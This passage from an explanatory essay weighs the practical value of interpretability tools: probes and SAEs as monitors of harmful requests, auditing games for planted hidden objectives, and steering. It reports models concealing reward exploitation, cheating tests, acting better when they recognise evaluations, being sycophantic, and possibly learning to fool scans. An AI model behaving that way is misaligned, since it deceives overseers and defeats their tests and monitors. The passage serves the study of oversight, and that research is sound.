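of them to do so. With $n=5$, that means 32 out of 1,024 inputs, and the chance of finding none is less than one in 100 trillion.

The computational no-coincidence conjecture holds that whenever a circuit has this property, there is a reason that a computer can check. More exactly, it holds that there is a single fast program that takes a circuit and a piece of advice and meets two conditions. For every circuit with the property, the program accepts when given some piece of advice whose length is at most a fixed power of the circuit's size, and for 99% of random circuits, no such advice exists.

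The program may wrongly accept a small share of circuits that lack the property, so the advice doesn't have to be a proof. Acceptance is still strong evidence that the circuit is unusual. If the conjecture required the program never to be wrong, it would imply that NP and coNP are the same, which most complexity theorists doubt.

Nobody has proved the conjecture, and even a proof would be far from a result about neural networks, because the conjecture covers only one property of one kind of circuit. The hope is that something similar holds for them. If a language model never produced a certain kind of harmful output on any of an enormous number of prompts, there might be a reason in its weights that a program could check without running every prompt. But the conjecture gives no method for finding the advice, which could be longer than the circuit itself. People might also be unable to understand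 the advice, even though a computer could check it.

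## What is partial understanding useful for?

An engineer who wants to block harmful requests doesn't need the exact, complete explanation that the theorems concern. But the engineer may not need the model's internals either, since a second language model could simply read each request. An internal method is useful only if it does something that watching the model's behaviour, or using a simpler tool, doesn't do as well. Its contribution is

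$$\text{uplift}=P(\text{success with the method})-P(\text{success with the best alternative})$$

and many disagreements about whether a method is useful come down to the choice of alternative.

### Monitoring

A monitor needs only the lowest grade of understanding, reading information, because it can raise an alarm without anyone knowing how the network uses that information. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs make better monitors than plain linear probes for detecting harmful intent in requests to a Gemma 2 chat model with 9 billion parameters. Some of the harmful requests came with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Some harmless ones looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous instruction. The researchers trained the monitors on some of these disguises and tested them on others.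 They scored each monitor by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUC of 1.

The linear probe scored 0.999 on the new disguises. Single SAE features generally did worse, even on the training examples. A probe on about 20 features could fit the training examples but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on new disguises. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a probe that can use only a few readable features has less chance to pick up accidental patterns.

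Part of the reason is that SAEs lose information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on an SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, its AUC fell by about 0.002 on familiar kinds of request, but by 0.04 to 0.05 on new ones. Even a perfect SAE might have had trouble, because harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts.

A monitor with an AUC of 0.999 can still raise many false alarms. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and the monitor catches 99% of the harmful requests but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. In a million requests, it flags 99 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones, so somebody has to check the alarms. The experiment compared two ways of using activations, so it doesn't show that either is better than a language model that reads the request. The probe's clearest advantage is that it needs little extra computation,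 because the chat model has already computed the activations and the probe only adds a weighted sum.

### When the baseline improves

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made a similar comparison on 113 datasets, with tasks such as picking out front-page headlines or happy tweets. For each dataset, they fitted a logistic regression to the SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They compared this with five standard classifiers that used the model's activations directly.

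The researchers imitated an engineer who picks whichever method does best on validation data and then applies it to new data, because trying many SAE probes and reporting the best test result would have favoured SAEs. When they added SAE probes to the engineer's options, the engineer picked one for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance on new data fell slightly. An extra option can lower performance because a method sometimes does well on the validation data by luck.

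The researchers also tested whether SAEs help when good training data is scarce, using as few as two examples, very unequal classes, and datasets with up to half of the labels flipped at random. SAE probes brought no average improvement in any of these conditions, and they often did worse than logistic regression when the kind of text changed. One feature recognised the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 in French translations of the same texts.

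Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that use every token of a text, not only the last one. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, and the share on which the SAE probe won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the competing probes still saw only the last token. The researchers therefore gave them a comparable ability, with a probe that computes

$$\sum_t a_t\,(v^\top x_t),\qquad a_t=\frac{e^{q^\top x_t}}{\sum_s e^{q^\top x_s}}$$

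where $x_t$ is the activation vector at token $t$, the learned vector $q$ determines which tokens count most, and $v$ determines what to look for in them. The SAE probes' share of wins then fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers write that this kept happening. They would get a promising result for SAEs, and it would disappear once they had worked hard on the baseline.

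In later work, Lamsiyah and colleagues note that some positive results for SAE classifiers also came from comparisons with last-token baselines, but caution that this may not explain the whole disagreement, because the studies differ in other ways too. Newer SAEs may be slightly better, but the small upward trend that Kantamneni and colleagues found across eight designs spanning about two years was not statistically significant.

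SAEs did better at finding problems nobody had thought to look for. When Smith and colleagues examined the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless requests, they found one that responded to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The researchers corrected the data, which probably helped the linear probe too, so their comparison understates what the SAEs contributed.

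Similarly, an SAE feature for ungrammatical text led Kantamneni and colleagues to errors in a well-known grammar dataset. Three language models, voting on 1,000 of its sentences, disagreed with a quarter of the labels. An ordinary logistic regression turned out to identify the mislabelled sentences as well, although the single SAE feature agreed better with the corrected labels. For finding unexpected things, then, SAEs are a convenient tool but not always a necessary one. (The chess ideas that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero came from another method of searching activations.)

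### Auditing a model for a hidden flaw

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a flaw into a model and other people try to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game at Anthropic in 2025. Teams with and without access to the model's internals looked for a planted objective. The model had learned to exploit flaws in how training rewards answers, and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the objective. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that some of the teams used interpretability tools productively.

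The game showed that people can find a concealed objective, but four teams are too few to measure how much the internals helped. If one team has no access and exactly one team fails, chance alone would make them the same team one time in four. Searching the training data by meaning was also a good baseline for the SAE in that audit, and it requires no access to activations. The same people cannot play the game again once they know the answer.

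Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the audit thousands of times. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They did this in two ways for each behaviour, training on conversations that displayed it or on documents that described it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, for a total of 56 models. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and submitted ten guesses about the planted behaviour. It succeeded if any of them was right.

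The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which didn't use the audited model's internals. With that tool, another language model wrote many openings for plain text, and the audited model continued them outside the usual chat format. The next two best tools didn't use internals either. One had the audited model write the user's side of the conversation, and the other supplied the first words of its answer.

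The five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on the models trained more robustly against confession. Steering the model towards honesty was especially harmful. It reduced overall success to 22.3% because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent pursued these false leads.

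A tool's measured uplift can depend heavily on the alternative it is compared with. In one version of a model whose planted behaviour is scepticism about laws that regulate AI, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with an SAE, an uplift of 44 percentage points. But two of the outside tools each succeeded in 15 runs, so the SAE's uplift over the best alternative is −44 points. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words, succeeded in 14 runs.

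The agent sometimes failed to use the evidence it had. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. The SAE found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. A more capable agent than Haiku 4.5, which was a small model even at the time of the experiment, might get more out of the same features.

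It is also unclear how well planted behaviours represent natural ones. Narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's activations, which may make planted flaws easier to find from the inside. The best outside tool also benefited from how the researchers planted the behaviours. It succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents, where it could get the model to reproduce similar text. A flaw that arose by accident would not come from such documents. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and given the more robust training against confessing, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

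*How to train your model organism* (2026) found a related problem in models with planted biases about race, gender or age in clinical settings. The more often a model voiced its bias, the more often an auditor without access to its internals found it (correlation 0.79). A high success rate may therefore be due as much to how openly the model shows its flaw as to the auditor's skill. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that has an advantage on planted behaviours would keep it on natural ones.

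Information read from a model's internals is enough for auditors if they use it only to get ideas. Even if a feature label is wrong, it may suggest the right question, and the model's answers can then confirm the suspicion. Concluding that a model has no hidden flaw would require far more evidence, since a failed search may have missed one.

### When a model recognises the test

Interpretability has also helped a developer assess a model before release. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Neel Nanda and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one.

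Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used two contrasting prompts to compute a steering vector for awareness of being tested, then subtracted the vector from the model's activations. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

This passes the test of usefulness better than most of the SAE results, because the behavioural tests had stopped working. The obvious alternative is to write tests that the model can't distinguish from real use, but Google DeepMind considers this very difficult in the long run. SAEs did no better here than the steering vector, which required only one pair of prompts.

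The 8% figure does not measure how the model behaves in ordinary use, because the vector removed only part of the model's awareness of being tested, and subtracting it may have caused some of the bad behaviour directly, as random directions can. Google DeepMind calls such side effects a core difficulty in this kind of work. The result was still a good reason not to trust the 0%. Getting it required causal control, but not an understanding of how Sonnet recognised a test.

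### Changing what a model does

Simple steering methods also tend to do better in comparisons. Lamsiyah and colleagues report an experiment on making Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. A steering vector made from average differences in activations scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while one made in the same way from SAE features scored 42.3. The two vectors acted on different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap. For many languages, an ordinary user could also ask for the language in the prompt, without steering.

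Kantamneni and colleagues cite some positive results for SAEs. In one, removing SAE features was better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) when labelled examples were scarce. In another, researchers used SAE features to remove bias from a classifier. However, in a test of this kind on gender bias, deleting gendered words from the text later proved to work well too.

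These experiments use short prompts and a single response. Many current systems are agents, which take a series of actions and respond to the results, so an error can depend on everything that came before. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) tested standard interpretability tools on an agent that used live websites. At each step, the agent had to choose from a list of the actions available on the page, but it often made one up. When the task was to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, for example, it tried to type into a search box that was not on the list. Of 2,071 actions in 300 episodes, 32.6% were invented in this way.

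A linear probe on the last token of the prompt predicted invented actions with an AUC of 0.80, before the agent had written anything. The researchers then used a probe direction from slightly later, where the agent begins to name its target, to steer the agent back towards valid actions. They also tried strengthening or weakening the attention heads and MLPs that seemed to be involved.

| Intervention | Invented actions fixed | Valid actions broken |
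|---|---|---|
| Steer along the probe's direction | 85% | 7% |
| Strengthen attention in layer 22, weaken MLPs in layers 22–24 | 8.9% | 2.4% |
| The same, with attention in layer 27 strengthened too | 5.9% | 27.6% |
| Strengthen the ten heads with the largest measured effects, weaken three MLPs | 4.4% | 3.5% |

If the steering figures held for all 2,071 actions, the number of invented ones would fall from 675 to about 200. That is a large improvement, but a simpler solution is a short program that checks each proposed action against the list of available ones, catches every invented one, and prompts the agent to try again. The probe gives an earlier warning, and steering avoids the need for a second attempt. Neither ensures that the action is sensible; the figures count only whether it was available.

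The steering also depended on how the prompt was formatted. When the researchers changed the list from JSON to a numbered list, the probe became much less accurate and the steering much less effective. The direction apparently combined the tendency to invent actions with the format of the list.

Aghzal and colleagues could not find a circuit, for reasons that would apply to many agents. Activation patching needs two runs that differ in one controlled respect, but two steps of a web task usually involve different pages and different histories. They tried to make pairs by deleting the action the agent had chosen, but this produced an invented action only 38% of the time and changed what the agent did afterwards. Corrupting the list also made no difference in about half of the valid steps, because the agent had used the same page element before and could recover it from its own history. A pretrained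 SAE did not help because the features that best separated invented from valid actions had no obvious connection to either.

The study therefore achieved causal control without explaining the mechanism. It used a small model and tasks of at most ten steps, and comparable runs would be even harder to find in longer tasks.

### Improving models

Knowing how existing networks work can help people design better ones. Christopher Potts gives several examples in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used their method for examining image classifiers to develop one of the best classifiers of its time. The discovery of induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated sequences, led to better state-space models. Studies of how transformers represent word order helped developers replace an early scheme that could not have handled today's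 very long texts.

The induction-head example used an account of one mechanism, and a probe or steering vector probably could not have replaced that account. But Potts also counts informal analysis of how networks learn and behave as interpretability. That definition covers almost any research that leads to a better network, even if the research never explains a mechanism. The examples are also successes reported in hindsight, with no comparison group of engineers who tried to make the same improvements by trial and error.

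Potts is less positive about interpretability's usefulness for safety, where he could not find a convincing success. His example is the version of GPT-4o that became extremely sycophantic in 2025. People noticed the problem in its behaviour, and OpenAI traced the causes through informal analysis and fixed them by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as is publicly known, nobody found a circuit behind the problem or used activations to warn of it. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, Potts would rely mainly on large teams that try to make it misbehave, and would invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail. The Sonnet 4.5 assessment, which came after his essay, looks like an early case of that failure. Interpretability exposed a problem with the tests, which is a contribution to safety but a narrower one than finding or fixing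 a dangerous mechanism.

### Practical goals or full understanding

Amodei wants much more than this, something like an MRI scan that would reveal a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to deceive or seek power and weaknesses that jailbreaks could exploit. Developers would scan a model, train it to fix the problems they found, and scan it again. He argues that behaviour is unreliable evidence of deception, since a deceptive model may lie when asked about itself. Testing can find individual jailbreaks but can't show that there are no others.

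That is a good argument for wanting such a scan, but it doesn't show that one is achievable. Amodei writes that Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, and he would bet on a dependable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Such a scan would not need to explain every computation, but it would have to detect problems that nobody had described in advance, which is much harder than reading a known property. The internal tools in AuditBench were far from able to do this in 2026, and at best raised success by a few percentage points on average. Repeatedly training a model until its scan looks clean would also be risky, because the model might only learn to produce clean scans while keeping its problems.

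Nanda and colleagues instead concluded from slow progress that researchers should choose a measurable task that stands in for a larger goal, such as finding the hidden aim of a specially trained model or predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. Their team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them by how accurately they rebuilt activations with few features, and learned little from this about whether the autoencoders were useful. They recommend trying simple methods first, including prompting, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and developing complicated ones only if those fail. They still regard complete reverse-engineering as one reasonable bet among several, but would judge it by its results on such tasks.

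A substitute task can also mislead. For example, a lie detector that responds only to a model's explicit thoughts, such as "I should lie now", could score very well on a benchmark but miss more strategic deception.

Others think that practical targets discourage the most important work. In 2025, Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, defended full understanding as the aim. A commenter on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* argued that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's mechanics or Darwin's theory of evolution, and that scientists who pursue only what should be useful within ten years will miss such discoveries. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, and that these could substantially reduce the risks from AI even if nobody ever understands intelligence from first principles. One weakness of the historical argument is that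 people remember Newton and Darwin and forget the curious researchers whose work led nowhere. But if practical tasks reward only quick results, they could make a slow programme that eventually succeeds look like a failure.

Part of the disagreement is about what happens when conditions change. The web agent's steering direction lost much of its effect when the format changed, and an engineer could not have predicted this from the direction itself. Researchers who worked out how a sparse transformer counts brackets correctly predicted that it would fail on long lists. But a tester who happened to try longer lists would have found the same failure, and the researchers could work out the mechanism only because they had trained a small model to be readable.
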